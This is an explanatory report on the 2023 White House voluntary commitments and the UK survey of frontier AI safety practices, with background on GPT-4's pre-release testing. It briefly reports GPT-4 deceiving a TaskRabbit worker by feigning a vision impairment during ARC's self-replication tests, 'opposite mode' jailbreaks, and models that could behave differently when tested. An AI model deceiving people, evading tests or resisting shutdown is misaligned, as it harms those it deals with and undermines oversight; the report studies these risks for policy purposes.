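# Government lists of frontier AI safety practices and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2024

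## AI safety practice before the first government list, to mid-2023

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments published three lists of safety practices for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The White House issued the first, the UK government issued the second in October 2023, and the UK and South Korea jointly issued the third in Seoul. None of the lists was a law. Many of the practices on them were already known by the spring of 2023. A few companies followed some, researchers had proposed more, and a survey had found near-unanimous agreement among experts on some.

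### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and writers define the term differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) limits it to highly capable models that may pose a severe risk to public safety. The paper says that a binding rule would need a much more precise definition, and that its authors did not yet have one they trusted.

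A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, so a thief who took GPT-4's weights could use GPT-4 without OpenAI's filters or monitoring.

*Red-teaming* is testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it do harm. For example, one of OpenAI's testers linked GPT-4 to chemistry search tools and a purchasing tool to find a commercially available substitute for a known compound. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as give workable instructions for a biological weapon. The two overlap because a red team often looks for a particular capability.

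*Alignment* means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. A model that resisted being shut down would be misaligned even if it did its other work well. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In an early example from May 2023, leading developers committed to a public evaluation of their systems that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, according to PBS.

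### Two accounts of what was wrong

People who worried about frontier AI in 2023 could have either of two concerns. One was the *adoption gap*, meaning that companies were not using safety practices that already existed. For example, a company might release a finished model without giving it to outside testers, even though it could have done so.

The other was the *knowledge gap*, meaning that nobody knew how to do what safety required. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers test both what harm a model is able to do and whether it has the propensity to do it. Ability is easier to test, because a tester can set a task and watch. Propensity is harder, because a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes "situational awareness", which covers the ability to tell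 the two apart. A model with that ability could pass every behavioural test and still act differently after release, and in 2023 nobody knew how to build a test that would rule this out.

Both accounts can be true, since a company may skip existing tests that would not have settled the main question anyway. Publicity, customer pressure or law can narrow an adoption gap, but closing a knowledge gap takes research, which may fail. The knowledge gap also makes the adoption gap harder to close, because a company has less reason to pay for a test whose result proves little, and a legislator has a weaker case for requiring it. A government list of practices is well suited to the adoption gap, but it helps with the knowledge gap only to the extent that it gets companies to find out things they do not know.

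### What OpenAI did before it released GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, as Guzman reported that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of its safety work published with the model, describes in detail what a leading company did before any government had asked for anything specific.

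The work began in August 2022, when OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to attack early versions of the model. It recruited more than 50, from fields that included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. It then used the testers' findings to guide its *mitigations*, meaning measures that lower a risk.

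OpenAI applied safety measures to GPT-4 at several stages. It filtered some erotic text out of the training data. It then paid people to write example answers and to rank the model's own answers from best to worst. It trained a second model to predict those rankings and used the predictions as a reward signal to adjust GPT-4, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For refusals, it added another reward signal by having a copy of GPT-4 grade each answer against a written rubric, which distinguished, for instance, a plain refusal from an evasive one. For the finished model, OpenAI had usage policies, automated classifiers and human reviewers who could warn, suspend or ban users.

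By OpenAI's own measurements, this had a large effect. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, and on a public set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI called its mitigations "limited" and wrote that they "remain brittle in some cases". It printed examples of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's refusals. In one, the user told the model to answer in an "opposite mode". OpenAI explained that further training changes how a model behaves, but the underlying ability to produce harmful content remains latent.

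In a more limited evaluation of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put GPT-4 in a loop that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then examined whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring a human through the errand service TaskRabbit. In the best-known exchange, the model got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

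ARC had no access to the final model released to the public, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions ARC tested. ARC also could not give the model extra training for the task, which might have changed the result. OpenAI wrote in its own report that ARC would need to test the final model and give it this training before anyone could reliably judge these capabilities in the released version, but it released the model without waiting for this. This is a small, well-documented example of the adoption gap.

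In the same report, OpenAI asked for more research into how to evaluate models for situational awareness, persuasion and long-term planning, and how to explain the inner workings of systems it described as black boxes. It also listed the risk that the launch could lead developers to race each other and lower their safety standards, and gave this as one reason it had spent six months on safety work. Expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce this risk, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended.

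### Two letters and two meetings

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, is dated 22 March, eight days after the launch of GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent scientists and the founder of the Montreal institute Mila, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

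The letter contains both diagnoses, sometimes in a single sentence. The signatories complained about conduct, saying that labs were in a race and that nobody was doing the planning such a technology calls for. They also wrote that not even the makers of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, a problem that better conduct alone would not fix. They proposed a pause of at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This was somewhat optimistic, because six months was a short time to learn to control systems that nobody could reliably control in March. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

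Governments first responded by meeting with the companies. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden joined briefly to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before release. According to the White House (2023), the talks covered openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and their security against attack. Officials and executives agreed that more work was needed "to develop and ensure appropriate safeguards". The word "develop" is an early sign that the government did not think every safeguard already existed, though a diplomatic summary of a meeting is limited evidence.

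Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held a similar meeting on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and measures including voluntary actions that the labs were considering, according to the joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives also agreed to work with a new government taskforce on AI safety, which had £100 million in initial funding. Neither the US meeting nor the UK one produced the moratorium or the new regulator that the March letter had demanded.

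The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was released on 30 May, six days after Sunak's meeting. In one sentence, it states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day, including the chief executives of three frontier AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether this was a marketing ploy. The statement raised the pressure on governments to ask for something, but it named no practices they should ask for.

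### What the experts agreed on

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had published a partial answer the same month in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The paper reported a survey they ran from 26 April to 8 May at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" as the companies trying to build it. They invited 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the labs should do on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

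The average rating was 1.39, and no statement had a negative average. Seven practices won the agreement of 98% of respondents, which in a group of 51 means everyone but one person:

- risk assessment before release
- dangerous-capability evaluations
- model audits by third parties
- red-teaming by outsiders
- safety restrictions on how people may use a model
- monitoring of models after release
- internal review of research before publication

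Support was weakest for telling rival labs about a coming release (0.4) and for not releasing models far more capable than any existing one (0.6).

Schuett and colleagues also looked for public evidence of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already doing. Comparing their findings with the ratings gives a rough measure of the adoption gap in May 2023.

| Practice | Average rating | Public evidence from the three companies |
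|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.9 | All three at work on them |
| Red-teaming | 1.8 | Common practice at all three |
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | OpenAI had announced plans; nothing similar from the others |
| Risk assessment before training | 1.6 | None found |
| Emergency response plan | 1.6 | None found |
| Rewards for reporting flaws ("bug bounties") | 1.5 | OpenAI only |
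| Board committee on risk | 1.4 | Apparently none had one |

Labs chose what to disclose, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that a company did nothing. Still, disagreement among the labs' own staff probably does not explain the gap. The 25 respondents who worked at such companies gave a higher average rating (1.54) than respondents from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36), though they answered for themselves and not for their employers. They supported notifying a government before a release less than academics did (0.5 against 1.5), but with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant.

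Agreement of this kind shows that informed people from different institutions think a practice is worth having, and a government that adopts it can expect little objection in principle. It does not show that the practice works, because the survey did not compare labs that used a practice with labs that did not, or count harms prevented. The statements were also abstract. Respondents endorsed third-party audits without being told what the auditor would examine or what result should stop a release, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that this vagueness raised agreement. They did not ask for reasons or specify whether a practice should start now or only as AGI approached. They also chose the experts themselves, mostly people with a record in this small field, who may overlook the same things.

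How well a safety practice works depends heavily on details that a one-line statement omits. Respondents strongly agreed (1.7) that labs should use state-of-the-art alignment techniques, which is sound advice even if the state of the art is inadequate. OpenAI had already applied two of the most popular practices to GPT-4. It used dozens of outside red-teamers, but jailbreaks still worked on the released model. It also commissioned a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the result could not support a reliable judgement of the version it released. OpenAI still found and reduced many risks through these practices.

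On 5 May, the day after the White House meeting, 21 of the invited experts discussed these details at an online workshop. One participant separated the obstacles to identifying best practices from the obstacles to spreading them, a distinction close to the one between the knowledge gap and the adoption gap. The group listed two obstacles to identifying them: the lack of criteria for audits and capability evaluations, and how fast the field was changing. The obstacles to spreading them included the incentive to race, the fear that a lab's caution would benefit only its rivals, and the worry that documented risks might become evidence in a lawsuit. The experts also drew up open research questions, including how to test "in a falsifiable way" whether an AI system is aligned. Enforcement was a central theme of the solutions they discussed. An outside auditor would need the missing criteria to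 check that labs kept to the agreed practices.

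## The White House voluntary commitments, July 2023

After the May meeting at the White House, officials and the companies began drafting a text. At the companies' request, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats. On 9 June Jeff Zients, President Biden's chief of staff, said in a podcast interview that the leading companies were "stepping forward with commitments" and that an announcement would follow soon. The administration chose voluntary commitments partly because it worried that regulation would come too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). It also consulted 20 other governments, including those of the UK, Japan and South Korea. The White House fact sheet, archived online as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists them all.

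Biden announced the commitments on 21 July with executives from the seven companies that had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list was short, but Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build a frontier model. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, noted that Apple and Elon Musk's company xAI were missing.

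Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By then it had launched its own AI features, called Apple Intelligence, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple's signature brought the total to 16 companies, which did not include xAI.

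### The eight items

The White House published the July text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It has a one-page preamble and eight numbered items under the headings safety, security and trust.

The first item is red-teaming. For every major public release of a new model, the companies promised tests by their own staff and by independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to five areas:

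- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- what a model can do when it has access to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although OpenAI had recruited nuclear experts to test GPT-4. The companies also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and to research interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its decisions) and ways to make models harder to misuse.

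The item has no rule about what a company should do with the results. Ee and O'Brien noted this in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published a few days after the announcement. They also noted that the companies had not said whether outsiders would test the final model or an earlier version that might still change. ARC had tested only earlier versions of GPT-4, and a company could do the same without breaking its promise.

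In the second commitment, on information sharing, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards, such as the voluntary risk guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency. The wording on sharing is looser. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities, emerging risks and attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could join and share very little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Amazon and Meta joined later.

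Under the third item, companies must treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs require it, watch for insider threats and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The companies did not define "appropriately". Fist warned that in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to matter. Any company that hopes to sell access to a model already has a commercial reason to guard it, but that does not guarantee success. The week before the announcement, Microsoft was dealing with a Chinese government hack of US officials' email that involved one of its own closely guarded keys.

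This item covers only "unreleased" weights, and Meta had just published the weights of its language model Llama 2 for anyone to download. According to the fact sheet, companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which leaves the decision with the company. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", noting that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model had appeared online within a day of its release.

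Fourth, companies promised to reward outsiders who find and responsibly report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by including AI systems in their existing bug bounties. This works best for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where one repair protects every user. Michael Depp, also at CNAS, pointed out that people who have downloaded a model must each fix their own copy, so attackers could learn of a flaw from a careless report before users have fixed it.

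In the fifth item, companies agreed to develop watermarks (signals hidden in the content itself), provenance data (a record of where the content came from), or both, so that people can tell when a picture, video or sound came from an AI system. They also agreed to build tools to check whether a given piece of content came from their own system. The label should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Content that is easy to tell from reality is exempt, as is content such as the standard voices of AI assistants. Content from systems introduced before the company's watermarking is ready is also exempt, and there is no deadline for having it ready.

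This item does not cover text, even though the best-known AI products of 2023 were chatbots. Some early coverage got this wrong. *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (Axios, 2023), for example, listed text among the things companies would mark. The fact sheet's broad reference to content that is "AI generated" probably contributed to the mistake. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical difficulty or politics had kept text out.

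Under the sixth item, companies commit to publishing a report with each significant new model. The report covers the model's capabilities and limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, effects on fairness and bias, safety evaluations, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI had already released much of this information with GPT-4.

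The last two items are the broadest. In the seventh, companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks and "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research and privacy, and protecting children. In the eighth, they promise to support the use of frontier AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. The eighth is more about the benefits of AI than its safety, and companies already had good reasons to pursue those benefits.

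### What a company would need to keep each promise

The White House grouped the commitments by purpose. The table below sorts their parts by what a company would need in order to keep them. This sorting is the report's own; neither the White House nor the companies used it.

| Item | Acts possible with existing means | Acts whose worth depends on an unsettled method | Promises to do research |
|---|---|---|---|
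| 1. Red-teaming | Hire outside testers; publish procedures | Find a model's dangerous capabilities | Interpretability; resistance to misuse |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum | Agree standards for red-teaming | None |
| 3. Model weights | Limit access; watch for insider threats; store weights securely | None | None |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Set up a bug bounty | None | None |
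| 5. AI-generated content | Attach provenance data | Make watermarks that survive editing | Work on a shared technical framework |
| 6. Public reports | Publish a report with each model | Show that the model is fit for release | None |
| 7. Societal risks | Support trust and safety teams | None | Bias, privacy and AI safety |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support education and training | None | Climate, cancer and cyber defence |

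A company could have started most of the actions in the first column within weeks. These actions address the adoption gap, and some, such as the bug bounty, meant real change even for leading labs.

A company can fully carry out an act in the next column and still learn little from it. If a red team spends a month trying to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model and fails, the model may be unable to produce them, or the team may not have found the right prompt. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that there was "no straightforward way" to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities, though he welcomed red-teaming as a response to that problem. An honest public report of an inconclusive test is inconclusive too. Withers also noted that someone who wants to avoid detection can usually defeat watermarks by altering the content, for example by editing an image further.

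Progress on these methods would have to come from research, but the research promises are the vaguest part of the text. They set no budget, deadline or question to answer, so a company with a single interpretability researcher could claim to be meeting them. The White House recognised the knowledge gap in its list, but the list was much more specific about practices that companies could already adopt.

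The commitments left out practices that had nearly unanimous support in the survey by Schuett and colleagues two months earlier. They include external red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not third-party audits, monitoring of models after release or safety restrictions on use. The sixth item commits a company to say which uses of its model are inappropriate, but not to prevent them.

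### Which models the promises covered

Five of the eight items (red-teaming, security of model weights, reporting of flaws by outsiders, watermarking and public reports) apply only to models "within scope". In July, this meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The five items therefore covered no model on the market when the seven companies signed. Llama 2, which was less capable than GPT-4, was also out of scope.

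The White House changed the test for which models are in scope when the second group of companies signed in September. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for that group, covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

For example, suppose GPT-4 scores 100 on a single scale of overall power, and a software company whose best model scores 60 trains a new one that scores 80. The July wording does not cover the new model, because 80 is below the industry frontier. The September wording does, because 80 is higher than the company's previous best of 60, so the company must red-team the model, protect its weights and publish a report. If the company then releases a cheaper model that scores 55, neither wording covers it, however many people use it.

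The change made sense because several of the September signatories were not competing to build the world's most powerful model. Under the July wording, they could have signed without taking on any duty for a particular model. But the September text also adds qualifications. Companies had to red-team for the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. A company could cite a confidentiality agreement with a customer as a reason not to share information.

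Both wordings are hard to apply because neither gives a test for whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. A new model might be better than its rival at coding but worse at chemistry. The word "current" in the July wording was also somewhat unclear. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would always apply to later models stronger than GPT-4. If it meant the date of each new release, they would not apply to a model that only matched the leading one, and a model released a few years later could be far stronger than GPT-4 and still be out of scope.

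### Limits stated in the text

The first item acknowledges that model evaluation, including red-teaming, is "an open area of scientific inquiry" in which more work remains. The September version contains the same sentence. The White House and the companies evidently believed that safety required more than adopting known practices. On the day of the announcement, according to Axios, the White House admitted that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called this "a bad place to be in".

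In the July preamble, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, rules and oversight would be necessary. The September text has no such preamble, but the White House called the commitments an "important bridge to government action" in the accompanying announcement.

The companies also limited how long the promises would last, saying they "intend" to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, found the clause understandable but warned that such legislation could take a long time in the United States. The promises could then remain the main federal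 arrangement for years, although they were meant as a first step. They outlasted Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which built on them and which the government later rescinded.

### Reactions in July 2023

Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said bringing all the labs together in such a competitive industry was "a big deal". He thought it was a significant promise to let red-teamers try to break his company's models and to share their methods with competitors. Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step but said they must lead to binding regulation. The administration largely agreed. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said the government would need legislation to obtain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable".

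Many of the critics asked who would check that companies complied. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Claims Journal (2023), noted that some of the promises involved third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Axios found no metrics for judging whether a company had complied, and the White House could not give a timeline for outside checks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), companies did not need approval from any specific outside group to release a model, and they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

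Morar and Trivedi wanted deadlines, independent audits and consequences for companies that fell short. They also wanted advocates and academics to help write the standards, since the text commits companies to consulting civil society only "as appropriate". Because the commitments lacked criteria for judging compliance, Wang and colleagues later had to break the eight items into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score the companies.

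Other critics thought the companies had promised too little. A New York Times report, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the commitments "largely the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who said the companies' practices already reflected them. This was mostly true of red-teaming at the leading labs but less true of bug bounties. Companies behind the frontier probably had the most to change, but the July scope clause exempted their models from the most specific promises until they caught up.

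Some objected to how the deal came about. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not address voluntarily, because the results might affect their business models. Her argument has some support, since the companies promised nothing about jobs, market competition, the environmental effects of building models, or the use of copyrighted work in training.

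Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, made the strongest case for the commitments. She argued that they could have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the promised tests and reports would give it evidence. She also thought voluntary disclosure might work where a law would fail. Courts had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. A law that forced AI companies to open their models and data might be struck down for the same reason.

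Nonnecke conceded that companies have a financial incentive to write flattering reports about themselves. Her argument has a further difficulty, because a deception case needs a claim that someone can show to be false. A regulator could check whether a company had set up a bug bounty, but would have much more trouble proving that it had failed to "empower" its trust and safety team.

People also disagreed about how the deal would affect the chances of a law. Axios suggested that it could become an excuse to delay the stricter bills then before Congress. The New York Times thought it unlikely to slow legislation, because the promises were so general. Ee and O'Brien wrote that the commitments might become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

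### The codes that followed

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments took up the eight items again ten months later, after two other voluntary codes had come out. In September 2023 the Canadian government published its Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems. As its title suggests, the code is also meant for organisations that manage such systems without having developed them. The White House had addressed this difference only in a general sentence in its own September text, recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role.

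In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, a series of AI talks that Japan led that year. The White House had promised in the July preamble to work with allies on such a code, and had already consulted the other six G7 governments about its own list.

The White House asked its signatories to report on each new model in scope, but never asked them to report whether they had kept their commitments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later added a reporting scheme to the G7 code, in which participating companies publish an account of how they apply the code.

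## The UK survey of emerging safety processes, October 2023

The UK government had asked companies for similar accounts before the OECD scheme existed. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wrote to leading AI companies asking them to describe their safety policies. They published their answers on 27 October, five days before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of the practices that such a policy might contain.

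The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The list the government published online alongside the companies' answers also includes Inflection. These are the same seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, except that Google DeepMind answered the UK survey for Google.

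The companies were answering a government request that came before the survey. Anthropic gave its answers in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the survey came out, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. On 9 November, ministers nevertheless described the companies' answers as replies to the survey, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The answers are evidence of what each company chose to write about nine broad areas, but not of whether it accepted the practices that the government then listed under them.

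The government thanked nine organisations for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. Three had already been involved in that spring's events: the Centre for the Governance of AI had run the expert survey, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tested GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute had published the letter calling for a pause. The others were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Computer Society, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also contributed. The government also showed the document to the companies before publication, but did not record what they thought of it or whether their views led to any changes.

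### Nine areas and 42 categories of practice

The survey has nine areas, which the government divided into 42 categories of practice.

| Area | Categories | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Fix in advance the level of risk that the company will accept |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | 4 | Let independent outsiders test a model before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Tell the government about a model before training it |
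| Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Screen staff to lower the risk of theft by insiders |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Publish a clear way for outsiders to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore databases of a model's output that auditors can search |
| Research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Build tools that defend against harms from the company's own models |
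| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Cut back access for users who keep triggering content filters |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Search training data for material that could give a model dangerous capabilities |

Six of the areas come from the White House list. The UK government combined two of the White House items, information sharing and public reports, and dropped the one about using AI to solve society's problems. It added capability scaling, misuse monitoring and data controls because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had promised in July. The UK survey also includes third-party audits, monitoring after release and safety restrictions on use, which the White House had left out.

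The areas carried over from July also became much more specific. The White House had asked for tests by independent experts but left the terms to the companies. The UK government said these experts should have enough time and be able to train the model further. They should also get a version without its safety measures, because a user might find a jailbreak and a thief could strip the measures out. Where possible, they should see related models of different sizes and the other parts of the finished product, such as its filters. Following this advice would have fixed some of the main weaknesses of ARC's evaluation of GPT-4.

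The advice on reporting also goes further. Before training a model, a company would tell the government how much computing power it planned to use, describe the data, and give evidence from smaller models that the full training run would not be too dangerous. It would also report security and safety incidents, including near-misses.

Security has the most categories and is the least experimental area. Much of it is ordinary good practice for any company with valuable secrets, such as checking suppliers, training staff and planning for a break-in, and the government could refer companies to existing guidance from its National Cyber Security Centre. These practices were already well understood in 2023, so the remaining problem was getting companies to adopt them. The government also noted, however, that AI systems have some weaknesses that standard security does not cover.

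### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

*Responsible capability scaling* is a procedure in which a company decides in advance what it will do if its next models turn out to be dangerous. A company can agree to stop more easily before it has spent a large sum on a model than afterwards. The government mentioned cyberattacks as a risk for which a company might set a limit but gave no figures, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

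Suppose a company worries that its next model could break into corporate networks on its own. It starts by assessing the risk before training, because someone could steal or leak a trained model even if the company never releases it. The company asks security experts for forecasts and looks at how people have misused earlier models. It also builds 50 simulated company networks and counts how many its current model can take over without human help. The model takes over 4, and the company expects the next one to take over about 8.

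The company then sets a *risk threshold*, a level of risk or capability fixed in advance, at which it must add mitigations or stop. It wants to avoid releasing a model that would let an unskilled criminal take over a typical firm's network. That goal is too vague to test, so the company sets the threshold at 20 of the 50 simulated networks. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them.

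A model's abilities can grow quickly between tests, so a company that waits for its model to reach 20 might find it already at 26. The government therefore suggested adding a safety margin by setting a lower threshold that triggers action early. The company in this example chooses 10, then commits to particular mitigations at each level.

| Networks taken over, out of 50 | What the company commits to in advance |
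|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Its ordinary safeguards |
| 10 to 19 | Tighter security for the weights before its own staff use the model; filters against hacking requests and identity checks on customers before release |
| 20 or more | No further training and no release until the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service |

Once trained, the new model takes control of 14 networks, well above the forecast. The company tells the government that the model has passed the lower threshold and what it plans to do about it. It tightens security before staff start using the model, then adds the filters.

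The company then assesses the remaining risk, since the mitigations may not work as well as it hoped. It had decided to accept the model taking over no more than 3 networks with the filters switched on. Red-teamers spend two weeks rewording their requests and get the model to take over 7, so the company improves the filters and tests again, and this time the model takes over 2. The company informs the government again and releases the model to a few hundred customers before offering it to everyone. The government recommended small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

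A year later, the company's next model takes over 23 networks halfway through training. The company has not finished the security measures it agreed on for this level, so it pauses training until they are ready. If a model already on sale had reached 23, perhaps because of a new hacking tool, the company would have had to restrict customers' access. The government therefore advised companies to prepare for a pause by warning customers that one might happen and planning how to limit the disruption.

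The procedure also requires *external verification*, a check by someone outside the company that it did what it said it would. An auditor could repeat the 50 tests, read the training records to see whether the company stopped at 23, and check whether the extra security was in place before staff used the earlier model. For accountability inside the company, the government suggested that the board approve the policy and that named individuals answer for the key decisions.

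The procedure is sensible, but it depends heavily on the tests. A score of 14 applies only to these 50 networks and to the tools and prompts the testers used. A criminal with better tools might have reached 22. The government acknowledged that nobody was likely to be able to define a set of tests that would detect all the identified risks reliably enough. It advised companies to also consider other evidence, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour. This makes the assessment better but harder to verify, because auditors who agree that a model took over 14 networks may well disagree about whether a forecast is worrying enough to stop a training run.

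The government also did not say how high a threshold should be. A company that chose 45 networks instead of 20 could follow every step and never have to stop. The government suggested that companies might set their thresholds in consultation with outsiders, including governments, and publish them, which would at least let others see that a company had chosen 45.

### A menu with no signatories

The government called its survey a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it warned readers not to treat the document as mandatory government policy. It said the companies were "best placed" to decide which practices applied to them.

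The UK survey is even weaker in legal terms than the White House list because it had no signatories and contained no promises. Seven companies had promised to do what was in the July text, so any of them that didn't would break a promise. Under the UK survey, a company that did not want outsiders to train its model further could decide that this practice did not suit its circumstances.

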